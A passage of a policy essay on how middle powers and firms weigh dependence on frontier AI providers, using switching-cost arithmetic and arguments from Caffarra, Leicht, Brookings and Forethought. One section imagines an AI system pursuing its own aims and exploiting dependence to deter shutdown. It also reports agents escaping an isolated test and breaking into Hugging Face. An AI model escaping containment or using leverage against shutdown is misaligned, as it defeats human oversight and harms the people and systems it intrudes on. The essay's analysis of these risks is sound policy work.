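If its switching cost *c* exceeds 30, the advantage of the frontier model, the factory ends up worse off than if it had never signed. Caffarra's warning is right for firms whose switching costs are larger than that advantage, and Leicht's bargain is worth taking for the others. Leverage over the provider also helps the factory, which keeps 5 more if a break would cost the provider 10 as well.

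Switching costs probably vary a lot. Cursor's were small because OpenAI's models served little of its users' traffic. They would be much higher for a chemical plant that had trained its staff and set up its control software around one model. The June order supports Caffarra's point about contracts, since no agreement with Anthropic could have prevented it. However, she treats open-weight models as a sufficient alternative, which is doubtful for the most demanding work.

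Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes a compromise in which middle powers pool resources for AI in health care, transport, telecommunications and critical infrastructure, where control matters more than price, and keep control over how they use it. This would leave most commercial users dependent but protect the services a government needs most in a dispute.

### AI systems that act for themselves

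In both the June order and the Cursor dispute, people decided whether to stop the service. A sufficiently capable AI system might pursue aims that neither its developer nor its government had chosen. If hospitals, banks and armies depended on it, shutting it down would hurt them, and each might hesitate to act alone. Hirschman thought that trade could create power without anyone planning it, and dependence on AI could do the same.

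No AI system has yet used dependence to extract concessions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so systems can already act outside the limits their developers set. But people could still turn the agents off, and OpenAI slowed development of a model afterwards. Unlike a coalition against the United States, a coalition against an AI system would need the provider's home government as a member, since that government could order a shutdown.

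Forethought proposes that middle powers use their remaining leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This would limit what the dominant power could do with its lead, but other states would have to rely on training they might be unable to inspect and trust that nobody changes it later.

### If one provider's lead kept growing

One provider might keep the lead if AI did much of the work of improving AI. If a provider started six months ahead and advanced 50% faster than its rivals, it would be eighteen months ahead after two years and thirty months ahead after four, measured by the rivals' rate of progress. The first two premises would then hold much more firmly, because customers would concentrate on one service that no rival could match.

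A growing lead would strengthen both Leicht's argument and Caffarra's, because refusal and dependence would both become more expensive. If the open-weight alternative in the factory example earned only 30 instead of 70, the factory would gain from signing unless its switching costs exceeded 70. But it would keep at most 65 instead of 85, and a cut-off would cost it far more.

Governments might also take control of the leading projects. Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, warns that state-run laboratories might not share their models even with close allies, and advises middle powers to contribute something that great powers cannot do without. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that a country without such a contribution could do little if the dominant power wanted its land or a military base.

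Supplier states' leverage over the leader might shrink at the same time. A leader with much better AI could design around Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory sooner, though it would still need years to build factories. States could best bargain or join a coalition before the gap became large, but the danger would also be easiest to dispute then. If rivals kept catching up within months, the dominant provider would have to keep its customers by serving them well, and threatening to cut them off would be much less effective.
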